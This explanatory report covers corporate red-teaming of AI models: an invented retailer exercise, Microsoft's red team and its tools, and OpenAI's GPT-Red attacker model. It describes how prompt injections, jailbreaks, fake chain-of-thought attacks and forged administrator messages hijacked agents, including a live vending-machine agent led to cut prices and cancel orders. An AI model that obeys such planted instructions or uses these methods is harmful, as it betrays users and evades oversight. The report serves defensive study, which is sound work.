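# Corporate red-teaming of AI models: how companies look for vulnerabilities, and what the results can assure

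## What an AI red team does and what assurance requires

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find and fix its weaknesses. Companies that develop large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write text) red-team their models before release, and firms that build products on those models have begun to do the same. Developers usually publish some of the results in a system card, which reports their tests of a model at release. Customers, insurers and regulators who read a system card mostly want assurance, which is evidence and argument that justify a stated claim about a system to someone who must rely on it. This requires more than a list of faults. Red-teaming can contribute to assurance, but how much depends heavily on the claim.

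### The term and its history

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and the American military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed similar exercises for AI. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the term spread quickly and its meaning broadened. A computer-security red team tries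 to break into a system, whereas a language-model red team may only be trying to make the model write a paragraph it should not. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes this change, from testing the model's security to provoking undesired or incorrect answers.

Official definitions of AI red-teaming still differ. The entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often together with the developer. *AI Red Teaming*, from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, calls it third-party evaluation. That wording would exclude internal red teams, whose testers work for the company whose system they attack, though many AI companies have such teams and call their work red-teaming.

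### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a furniture retailer is about to put an assistant on its website. (The retailer and all its figures are invented.) The assistant runs on a language model that the retailer rents from a developer. It answers questions about deliveries, reads customers' emails and product reviews, looks up orders, and can issue refunds of up to £100.

A red team first sets the scope of the test. Feffer and colleagues' question bank for red-teaming exercises starts with what is being tested, including the version of the model, its safeguards and the stage of its life cycle. The retailer decides to test the whole assistant, including its standing instructions, filters and refund tool, on a copy of the shop filled with made-up orders. Testing only the model would be cheaper, but it would miss failures between the model and the refund tool.

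The next step is to write a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can reach, and what counts as success. The retailer writes two. In the first, a dishonest customer with an ordinary account and a chat window succeeds by getting a refund that the shop's rules forbid. In the second, a stranger with no account can only leave text where the assistant will read it, and succeeds if another customer's address leaves the system. Neither covers an employee who tampers with the settings, so the exercise will produce no evidence about that threat.

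Then the testers attack. As the dishonest customer, they look for jailbreaks, which are inputs a user writes to get a model to produce what its rules forbid. They try false claims of authority, role-play, and requests spread over a long conversation. As the stranger, they use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it from the user's task. In a prompt injection, the user is often the victim rather than the attacker, such as an honest shopper who asked for a summary of the reviews. The testers write the first attacks by hand and have another language model produce variations. They settle on 20 goals and make ten attempts at each, 200 in all.

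An automated judge, here another language model, marks the transcript of each attempt as a success or a failure and counts 14 successes. Two people then check the marks. They reject three of the 14 because the assistant had announced a refund that the payment system never made, which the judge could not detect from the conversation alone. They also find two successes that the judge missed, so the corrected count is 13. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between the success criterion, which is what the company cares about, and the judge, which is an often highly imperfect stand-in for it.

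Thirteen successes in 200 attempts give an attack success rate of 6.5%. This rate is the share of attacks judged successful under one stated set of conditions. The 13 successes fell on eight of the 20 goals, so if the retailer counts a goal as reached when any of its ten attempts worked, the same log gives a rate of 40%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so comparing this 6.5% with another firm's per-goal rate of 40% would be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such mismatches are common in published comparisons of attack success rates.

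The team then rates the severity of each failure by the harm it would do and how likely someone is to bring it about. A £100 refund that took forty turns of lying to get is rated low. The leak of an address through a product review goes to the top of the list, because anyone can post a review and the person whose address leaks did nothing to cause it.

For the refunds, the engineers move the eligibility check out of the model and into the payment software, which rejects any refund without a matching return. For the leak, they block the assistant from customer records while it reads outside text. They cannot retrain a model they rent, so they also report the weakness to its developer. The team then retests with the original attacks, new variations that take the fix into account, and a batch of ordinary requests to check that honest customers can still get refunds. Majumdar and colleagues list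 the same steps of tracking, prioritising and fixing problems, then checking that the fixes cause no new ones, and they call red-teaming without these steps merely performative. The question bank also covers who is in charge of the fix and who gets to read the report, which are easy to leave undecided.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs scored the same way for every system. The retailer could run one with a thousand harmful requests on three rented models and compare the scores. Its red-team exercise would not allow that comparison. But a fixed set contains nothing about this shop's refund tool. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main advantage of red-teaming is that testers can adapt to the system in front of them and design inputs to find its worst behaviour. The report also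 cites research questioning whether red-teaming gives reproducible results, since the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change what it finds.

In a penetration test, authorised experts simulate a cyberattack on a computer system, network or application. At the retailer, they would attack the login page, the order database and the servers. An AI red team mostly leaves those alone and tests how the model responds to its input. The two kinds of testing overlap once a model can use tools, because a sentence in a review may then lead the model to access the same database that penetration testers would try to break into.

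An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system meets a standard. Auditors read records and interview staff, and they may commission red-teaming as one of their methods. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning from the security literature against treating a red-team exercise as an audit, because people who feel inspected share less about possible vulnerabilities. A regulator who uses "red-teaming" in a rule to mean all of these activities also risks making the requirement unclear. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes red-teaming as one phase of a broader testing process and says a loosely worded requirement would be wide open to interpretation.

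### Who tests, what they see and who pays

Internal testers have the most access. They can test unreleased versions and versions without safeguards, and they can take a finding directly to the engineer who has to deal with it. Microsoft's red team, which has tested a hundred generative AI products, is internal in this sense. The drawback is that the testers' employer also sets the launch date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product ships on time.

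Contracted testers are paid by the same company and see only what their contract allows. In the six published exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers had limited time and could use the model only through an interface for sending it requests. Subject experts had more time, and sometimes a version without guardrails. Testers short of time kept returning to areas where harmful output came easily, and may not have tested harder areas at all. Two testers at outsourcing firms, interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), described their job as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks, which is narrower than finding out whether a product will hurt anyone.

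Independent testers do not depend on the developer for their income. Some work for governments, and Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American AI testing institutes with finding safety issues that developers then addressed before release. Their usual difficulty is getting access. Most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When a developer gives more access, it does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the testers may publish. An outside firm that the developer chooses and pays is probably closer to a contractor than to an independent tester. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and the field to look urgently for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

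### Four claims and the evidence for each

The word "assurance" came from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance*. NIST defines it as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved, so assurance requires a claim. NIST defines an *assurance case* as a single document containing the claim, the argument, the evidence and the assumptions. After its retest, the furniture retailer might claim that a particular failure exists, that its fix stops the failure, that failures are rarer than some stated rate, or that the assistant is safe to release.

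One good record is enough to show that a failure exists. It should include the input, the system's version and settings, the output, and the reason the output counts as a failure. Because a language model can answer the same input differently each time, the team should also show that the failure recurs. Red-teaming is best at showing that failures exist. According to CSET (2025), it can prove that a system has a weakness but cannot guarantee that it has none.

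To show that the fix works, the retailer has to run the same attacks, with the same judge and settings, before and after the change. Otherwise, a drop in successful attacks may have another cause. If all 13 attacks that succeeded before now fail, the retailer knows only that those 13 fail. To support the wider claim that nobody can extract an address through a review, the retailer needs fresh attacks from people who know how the fix works and want to beat it. That claim is much easier to defend when the fix is a hard limit in ordinary software, as with the refunds, than when it is an extra instruction to the model.

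A claim about rates needs a different test. The testers picked attacks they expected to work, so the 6.5% that succeeded is weak evidence of how often the model would fail in a hundred thousand ordinary conversations, or against the attacks that real fraudsters will choose. To support a claim about either rate, the retailer would have to define the population of conversations or attacks, draw a representative sample, know how often its judge errs, and run enough trials. It is especially easy to read too much into a clean result, in which the testers found no failure. Bengio and colleagues warn that an absence of identified risks does not imply low risk, particularly when the red team had little access or few resources. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that we can calculate how low a failure rate a clean result supports; the arithmetic follows under "What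 a clean test result proves".

Claiming that the system is safe to release requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable and to whom, which no test can settle. The evidence also has to cover every serious kind of failure, including abuse by a dishonest employee, which both threat models left out. It has to show that customers get the same assistant the team tested, and that somebody will notice and act when it goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues call a finding that is right about one part but misleading about the whole an "abstraction error". The retailer would make this error if, a month after the test, it raised the refund limit to £500 and kept citing the old results.

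Developers who give a full argument for releasing a system call it a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses an acceptably low risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats red-teaming as one source of evidence for a safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety plans, marks down a developer that cites red-teaming without explaining why its protections are sufficient, on the grounds that red-teaming provides evidence but does not amount to proof.

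A company may make its own case, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts developers among those who can carry out assurance. Sceptical readers will want someone else to check it, and Brundage and colleagues grade such checks by how much assurance they provide. Their lowest level is an audit of one system over a few weeks, with access to several versions of the model and limited private information. In January 2026, they considered this the peak of current practice. The next level takes months and adds internal documents, staff interviews and a review of the company as a whole. The two highest levels, which they did not yet consider feasible, aim to rule out deliberate deception by the company.

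### Where the training data came from

Data governance concerns what went into a system rather than what the system does, which has been the subject so far. It consists of the rules and records that control where data come from, what rights attach to them, and how people use and delete them. Its evidence is mostly paperwork, such as licences, consent records, and logs of who copied which files and when. Majumdar and colleagues would like red teams to examine this stage too, from how a company collects data to how it tracks their lineage, but they observe that current exercises concentrate on flaws in the model.

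Both lines of work concern memorisation, in which a model retains training text closely enough that someone can recover it. Suppose the developer of the retailer's rented model had trained it partly on old customer-service emails bought from a broker. A red team could try to extract those emails, and if a stranger's phone number appeared, that would show the model had memorised it. If nothing appeared, the developer would still not know whether the broker had any right to sell the emails. The developer could learn that only from the records, but the records would not show what the model will repeat, since a model trained on validly licensed emails can still recite phone numbers from them.

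## Microsoft's red team and its hundred products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The team first tested older kinds of machine learning, such as programs that sort items into categories, for ordinary security holes and for inputs that would trick a program into a wrong answer. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 80 exercises the team has carried out since 2021 on over 100 generative AI products.

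SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that apps and features that use AI made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins (add-ons that connect a model to another service) 16%, and copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, 15%. So in about three-quarters of cases, the team was testing something larger than a model. The team has since become much busier, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 100 operations in 2025 alone.

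### From a finding to a release

The red team finds problems and the product teams fix them. Microsoft calls red-teaming the first step in identifying harms, followed by separate work to measure and manage them. For example, the red team might find that an assistant can leak a document, and other people then have to measure how often it does so and build a safeguard. A central review checks before release whether the product team has dealt with the risks.

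Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars inside a company's Microsoft 365 account, went through this process in 2026. Because it acts on a user's behalf, it qualified for an extra review Microsoft reserves for sensitive uses. The reviewers and the red team together identified the main risks, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and harmful content. The developers then ran their own tests and added safeguards. Cowork now asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. A limited group of customers got it in late March and everyone else in June. Microsoft says the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance", but does not say higher than what, or how many attacks the developers tried.

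Most of Microsoft's AI features cannot have had a red-team operation of their own. Staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for pre-release review between July 2025 and June 2026, while the red team ran about a hundred operations in 2025. The two periods only half overlap, and one operation can cover several products, but these facts can't explain so large a gap. The central team takes the new and high-impact cases, and product teams assess the rest against a company standard. A customer who hears that Microsoft red-teams its AI would still need to ask whether the red team tested the feature they are buying.

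### The threat-model scheme

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every attack in the same five parts. The *system* is the model or application under test. The *actor* is the person the testers imitate, such as a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm. The *tactics, techniques and procedures*, a term from computer security, are the method. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance; a technique is a way of carrying out that stage, such as a jailbreak; and a procedure is the steps needed to reproduce the attack. The *weakness* is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the harm that results.

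Microsoft's scheme has a field for the weakness, which the furniture retailer's threat models lack. Testers can often fill it in only after an attack has worked, so the scheme serves as a record of findings as well as a plan. Where they can, testers match tactics and techniques to public catalogues kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, which makes the findings easier for other security engineers to read.

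Two of the paper's five case studies show how much the scheme has to hold.

| Part | Video-processing service | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System | An application that uses generative AI to process video | A chatbot that runs on a language model |
| Actor | An attacker who can upload files | A user in distress |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Find an outdated component and exploit it with a malicious file | Play the part of the user over a long conversation |
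| Weakness | Server-side request forgery | Inadequate safety training |
| Impact | Access to internal resources and higher privileges | Possible harm to the user's mental health |

Server-side request forgery is a conventional security flaw that lets an outsider make a company's server send requests, including to internal systems the outsider could not reach directly. The video service had the flaw because it used an old version of a common video-handling program. The flaw was unrelated to the language model, and testers who only typed prompts would have missed it. The engineers updated the program and isolated it from the network. The fix is fairly easy to verify, since anyone with access can check the version number, try the malicious file again and confirm that the program is isolated.

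In the chatbot case, the testers played users who had no intention of attacking the system, for example people having depressive thoughts or talking about harming themselves, and watched how the chatbot replied as the conversation went on. To call a reply a failure, they first had to decide what a good reply would be, and reasonable people may disagree about that. More training or better instructions make bad replies rarer but don't rule them out. An entry in the "weakness" row can therefore be either a flaw that an engineer has permanently fixed or a tendency that will need monitoring for as long as the product is on sale.

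### Lessons for assurance

Much academic research on attacking AI concerns gradient-based methods, which use a model's internal numbers to calculate an input that will produce a chosen output. These methods take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well and sometimes better. One image-reading model was easier to mislead with instructions placed inside a picture than with similar instructions in text. In another operation, the testers wrote prompt injections by hand and used them against several parts of a system in turn until they could extract private user data.

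This is encouraging for small companies, which can find serious faults in their own products without a research laboratory. Buyers also have reason to look closely at which attacks a report covers, because a model that resists the most elaborate published attack may still fail against a patient person typing prompts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red-teaming from safety benchmarking. A benchmark can measure only harms that someone has already defined, and a new capability may bring harms that no one has. The team had no suitable test set for whether a persuasive language model could run scams, so it connected a model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to see how far it could automate a scam from start to finish. An exercise like this can show that a danger is real and give others material for a benchmark, but it does not produce a score. "Passed red-teaming" therefore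 means little unless the company also says what the testers were looking for.

The team thinks people are still needed, partly because automated judges are unreliable in specialised fields. A language model can usually recognise hate speech, but it is worse at judging whether an answer about medicine or chemical weapons is dangerous. What counts as harmful also varies between languages and cultures, although Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models, whose safety training was in English, kept most of their safe behaviour in the other, widely spoken languages the team tested. In a conversation like the one with the distressed user, the most useful check may be a tester noticing that a reply feels wrong. Testers see a lot of disturbing material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues want employers to let them step away from it and to support their mental health.

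The paper's last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Training can make that prompt harder to find but cannot guarantee that it does not exist. They therefore aim, as computer security long has, to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. For its Phi-3 models, Microsoft ran repeated rounds in which the red team found flaws in the model and the developers fixed them.

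If the goal is to make attacks harder, a company would naturally report how many hours, how much skill and what access its testers needed before they succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report this about their operations. They do advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted text may output anything, including any private information it can access. A product that stays safe under that assumption does not depend on the red team having found every attack.

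### What PyRIT automates

With so many products to test, the team could not keep doing everything by hand. In 2022 it began writing scripts for its own use, and in 2024 it released them as PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, which anyone can download and modify.

A tester chooses a target and a kind of harm, and supplies a first set of harmful prompts. PyRIT uses a language model to write more of them, sends them to the target, and scores the replies with a classifier or another language model. It has a simpler mode that sends one message per attempt, and another that uses the score to decide what to send next and continues the conversation until it reaches the tester's goal. It also saves the exchanges for later study. Microsoft reports that in one exercise on a Copilot system, the team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the results in hours instead of weeks.

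The tester still decides what to look for, sets the strategy and follows up in the areas where PyRIT has found problems. Microsoft says the toolkit does not replace manual red-teaming, which often uncovers blind spots. PyRIT's attackers are general-purpose language models, whereas OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack other models.

People also need to check the scoring. The retailer's automated judge miscounted five attempts in 200, and with several thousand attempts nobody is likely to read every transcript. According to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report, the company's researchers have found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of one AI system to judge another. PyRIT's thousands of scored replies are useful for deciding where to test next, but they are a poor basis for stating a failure rate.

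Microsoft has since taken the toolkit beyond the red team. In April 2025, it described a red-teaming agent that gives customers of Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI products, access to PyRIT's attack strategies (Microsoft, 2025). It announced two more free tools in *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026). RAMPART, which runs on top of PyRIT, lets engineers turn a red-team finding into a test that runs again every time they change the product. This addresses a weakness of one-off exercises, whose lessons, Microsoft admits, tend to stay in individual reports.

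Microsoft says that a finding turned into a test in this way is "permanently covered", but the test covers only attacks close to the original. Teams also choose their own pass mark. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs, so an agent that acts unsafely in one run out of five would still pass. That failure rate might be tolerable for clumsy replies, but not for sending a customer's address to a stranger.

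### The External Red Team Alliance

In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. It said that most safety testing still happens inside individual organisations, but that finding many of the most serious failures takes specialist knowledge, or familiarity with a language or region, that no single internal team can have. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the alliance's two parts. Microsoft has made gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on what they study. It is also building a network of specialists who will join its red-teaming directly in areas its own staff do not fully cover.

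The known gifts are small. The New York University group that studies the long-term risks of highly capable language models received $25,000, according to NYU (2026). *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports the same sum for a lab at the University of Washington. If every lab received that much, the total would be $450,000. The gifts have no conditions, which protects the labs' independence but also means no lab has to test a Microsoft product. Any direct effect on products will have to come from the specialist network, and Microsoft has not yet said what the network's members may see or publish.

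The 2026 transparency report describes an important flaw that external researchers found in Copilot. An attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the main audit log, which companies rely on to see who has read what. Microsoft fixed the flaw and searched over 90 million entries in a separate set of logs, where it found no evidence of exploitation or harm to customers. Like the flaw in the video service, this was a conventional security failure in an AI product.

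### "Security theater" and Microsoft's answer

Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues applied the phrase to AI in 2024. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they criticize the suggestion that it can deal with every possible risk. That criticism is hard to apply to Microsoft's team, which makes no such suggestion and whose paper ends with the lesson that the work will never be finished.

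Majumdar and colleagues note that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for judging a red-team exercise, which adds to the worry that some of it is for show. A company can choose a narrow question, test it thoroughly and truthfully announce that it has red-teamed its product. If the furniture retailer had tested only for dishonest customers, it would have found and fixed some minor refund fraud and looked diligent, while anyone who could post a review could still have extracted other people's addresses.

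Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, go further, arguing that the public has come to accept developers' safety claims because it sees routine testing and repair, not because the tools can make models as safe as claimed. No number of tests can cover everything a general-purpose model might do. Customers may also change a model after the red team has tested it, and Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. On this view, even a sincere red team gives its employer more credibility than its results justify. That seems too sweeping for a case like the video service, where the team found a specific vulnerability and the engineers fixed it. The argument is stronger when a company cites its red team as a reason to trust a product in general.

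Microsoft addresses the question of scope mainly by bringing in outsiders. In the year covered by its 2026 report, it worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and red-teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. It has also agreed to let the American and British government testing institutes examine its most advanced models before release, as have Google and xAI, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in the article that companies have to test for national security risks together with governments, which have expertise that companies lack. This is the strongest part of Microsoft's answer because the institutes don't depend on its fees. But they focus on national security and large-scale public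 safety, so they are unlikely to examine problems such as a leaked address or a badly handled conversation about self-harm.

For everyday products, Microsoft still largely decides what its testers look at and what the public learns. The paper does not name the products in its case studies, or say how many flaws the team found and how many of them product teams left unfixed. The 2026 report is also vague about results. Reviewers looked at more than 2,000 pictures from MAI-Image-2, an image generator, and judged "only a very small number" potentially harmful. Microsoft could publish that number, the scope of each major operation, and the threats each operation left out without helping attackers much. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how demanding its tests are.

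Majumdar and colleagues also object that red teams neglect the people and institutions around the model. They observe that most testing is in English and that few testers employed by companies know much about law, ethics or the societies where a product will be used. Microsoft has a better reply to this objection, because most of its hundred products were more than bare models and its scheme allows for users who mean no harm. One case study tested an image generator for gender bias by asking for pictures of people in various jobs without mentioning their sex. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, helped evaluate Copilot Health, which answers medical questions.

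These tests still cover only one conversation or one batch of pictures at a time, so they miss a user who comes to depend on a chatbot over six months, or the effect on an office where everyone relies on the same assistant. Microsoft names emotional dependency as a risk and has a new policy on it. It also studies how people use Copilot after release, which is probably the only way to find some social harms. Others begin with the decision to build the product at all, so Majumdar and colleagues want red teams involved from the start, asking whether the problem needs AI.

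Microsoft concedes much of this. When it released RAMPART, it wrote that the most expensive safety failures almost always come from design mistakes that nobody questioned early enough, and that by the time a red team finds them, the system is largely built. Clarity, a tool Microsoft released alongside RAMPART, asks a product team questions before the team writes any code and uses several AI models to examine the plan for possible failures. It may well catch mistakes that a late red-team exercise would find only at great expense. But the people who answer Clarity's questions want to build the product, and they can decide that their answers are good enough.

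## OpenAI's GPT-Red: a model trained to attack other models

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. The model looks for attacks on the company's other models, mostly prompt injections, and OpenAI uses those attacks to train new models to resist them. OpenAI built GPT-Red to supplement its human testers, including the outsiders it has brought in since 2022.

### The outside testers

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, trace the programme back to the launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator. For each exercise, OpenAI's staff chose which risks to examine, based on early test results and what they expected the model to be able to do, then looked for testers with relevant expertise. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E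 3, a later image generator, experience of disinformation and biased pictures mattered more. The testers could be individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms, and OpenAI also considered their backgrounds, locations and languages.

The version testers got depended on when they tested. Early in development, they might get one with no safety measures, which showed what the model could do but was awkward to use and unlike the eventual product. Later versions had some or all of the safeguards. Testers could attack the exact product only after release, when customers were already using it. Some testers sent requests through a programming interface, some used the product itself, and others used a platform that displayed several answers side by side. OpenAI usually asked them to record each prompt and answer, the kind of harm, and how serious it was.

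These testers sometimes found problems that no existing test covered. For example, GPT-4o, a model that can speak, occasionally replied imitating the user's voice. OpenAI also turned the testers' findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and then check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of testing is slow and expensive. Like Microsoft's team, they also warn about its effect on testers' mental health. As models become more knowledgeable, fewer people can judge whether an answer is dangerous. By 2026, OpenAI also complained that people could not write enough attacks, or varied enough ones, to train a model on.

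According to OpenAI, automated attackers often repeated known tricks or came up with new ones that didn't work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposed a training method to make attacks both varied and successful. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI described using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the agent in its web browser.

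### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In self-play, two sides train against each other this way. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with one attacker and many defenders. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model.

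Each round begins with a task, a defender, and a place where GPT-Red can insert its attack. For example, the task may be to deal with a user's emails, and GPT-Red may be allowed to rewrite the body of one. GPT-Red also receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outsider. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, and revises it based on the result. It submits a final version when it decides to stop or runs out of time.

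Automatic checks then reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red earns no reward for it. If the attack is valid, the defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out GPT-Red's goal. The defender earns a reward if it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task, so refusing everything would earn it little reward. The training process then updates both models and the next round begins.

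Each environment has its own threat model, within common limits. GPT-Red can change either one tool response, such as the result of a web search or the contents of an email the defender opens, or a small set of unprotected files. It cannot change the user's standing instructions. This closely matches the stranger in the furniture retailer's second threat model, except that GPT-Red knows more. It usually sees the user's latest message, can query the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes sees everything the defender did in response.

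OpenAI made most of these environments by adding an attacker to tasks it already used to train its models, such as browsing, coding and managing a calendar. As it trains models for new kinds of work, it can add an attacker to those tasks too.

OpenAI calls attacks through outside material *indirect* prompt injections. It also trained GPT-Red on *direct* ones, in which the user writes a message to override the developer's rules, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN. A direct injection is similar to a jailbreak because the user is the attacker in both, but OpenAI uses "jailbreak" only for attempts to obtain harmful content. It trained GPT-Red less on jailbreaks, images, and attacks spread over several messages.

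In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack, so Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine defenders. Attacks that beat one defender did not always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker had found weaknesses particular to each. In a separate, smaller experiment, defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning resisted direct injections better than those trained against a fixed attacker, even when the fixed attacker could test and revise its drafts. This is the clearest evidence that self-play itself contributes to OpenAI's gains, beyond giving models more attacks to practise on.

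The attacks also became more elaborate during training. One type, the fake chain-of-thought attack, imitates the notes a model writes while reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's text as its own. A group outside OpenAI independently discovered the same type at about the same time.

Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions had contributed to previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, but with GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement.

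### GPT-Red as an attacker

The best-known result compares GPT-Red with human red-teamers, who tried to hijack AI agents by indirect prompt injection in a public contest in late 2025. OpenAI made an internal copy of the contest, with scenarios and goals unlike those GPT-Red had trained on, and had GPT-Red write new attacks against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

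Part of that gap comes from trial and error. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to write one attack without testing it, and much better once it could try drafts on the target. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of tries, so GPT-Red's training helped too. The target, GPT-5.1, was also fairly easy to attack because OpenAI had not trained it against strong automated attackers.

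Wallace and colleagues add that people may think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, said in an interview quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) that it is "very, very good at finding exactly what will work". Noticing that a model has started to copy people's voices is a different skill, which the contest did not test because somebody had already decided what counted as a failure.

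OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product. Vendy, an agent from Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders goods. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on, and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. After many attempts in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three against the real agent, using a message whose forged data made it appear to come from a trusted administrator.

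This is strong evidence that the weakness exists, because the target was live and the results were easy to check. It is weaker evidence of what an ordinary thief could do, since few would have such a close copy to practise on. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were still being tested when it announced GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends that ordinary application code check every action against what the user is authorised to do. Like the furniture retailer's fix for refunds, this check would stop someone posing as an administrator, however convincing the message was.

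In the third test, GPT-Red attacked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The ten data-theft scenarios were all new to GPT-Red, which could choose their order and apply what it had learned from one to the next. GPT-5.5 attacked under the same conditions, and each attacker made three runs. The two did about equally well on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Ten scenarios are enough to suggest that GPT-Red is the better attacker, but they give little idea of how often Codex would leak data in actual use.

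### GPT-5.6 as a defender

GPT-5.6 comes as three models: the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's main claim is that Sol fails one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. A drop in failures from 30% to 5% would give the same ratio as a drop from 0.6% to 0.1%, so customers can't work out from the ratio how often attacks still succeed.

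OpenAI has also published success rates for attacks on GPT-5.6, and the rates depend heavily on which attacks are used. Some rates come from Wallace and colleagues. Others come from a passage that OpenAI added to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in August, and TechRepublic reported those rates for each model.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% of attempts on Sol |
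| GPT-Red's indirect injections, on the copy of the contest | 3.77% of attempts on Sol, 3.32% on Terra, 2.94% on Luna |
| Saved fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1%, against 94.8% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and unfamiliar tasks | Between 11% and 50%, depending on the test |
| Saved attacks by people in the 2025 contest | None |

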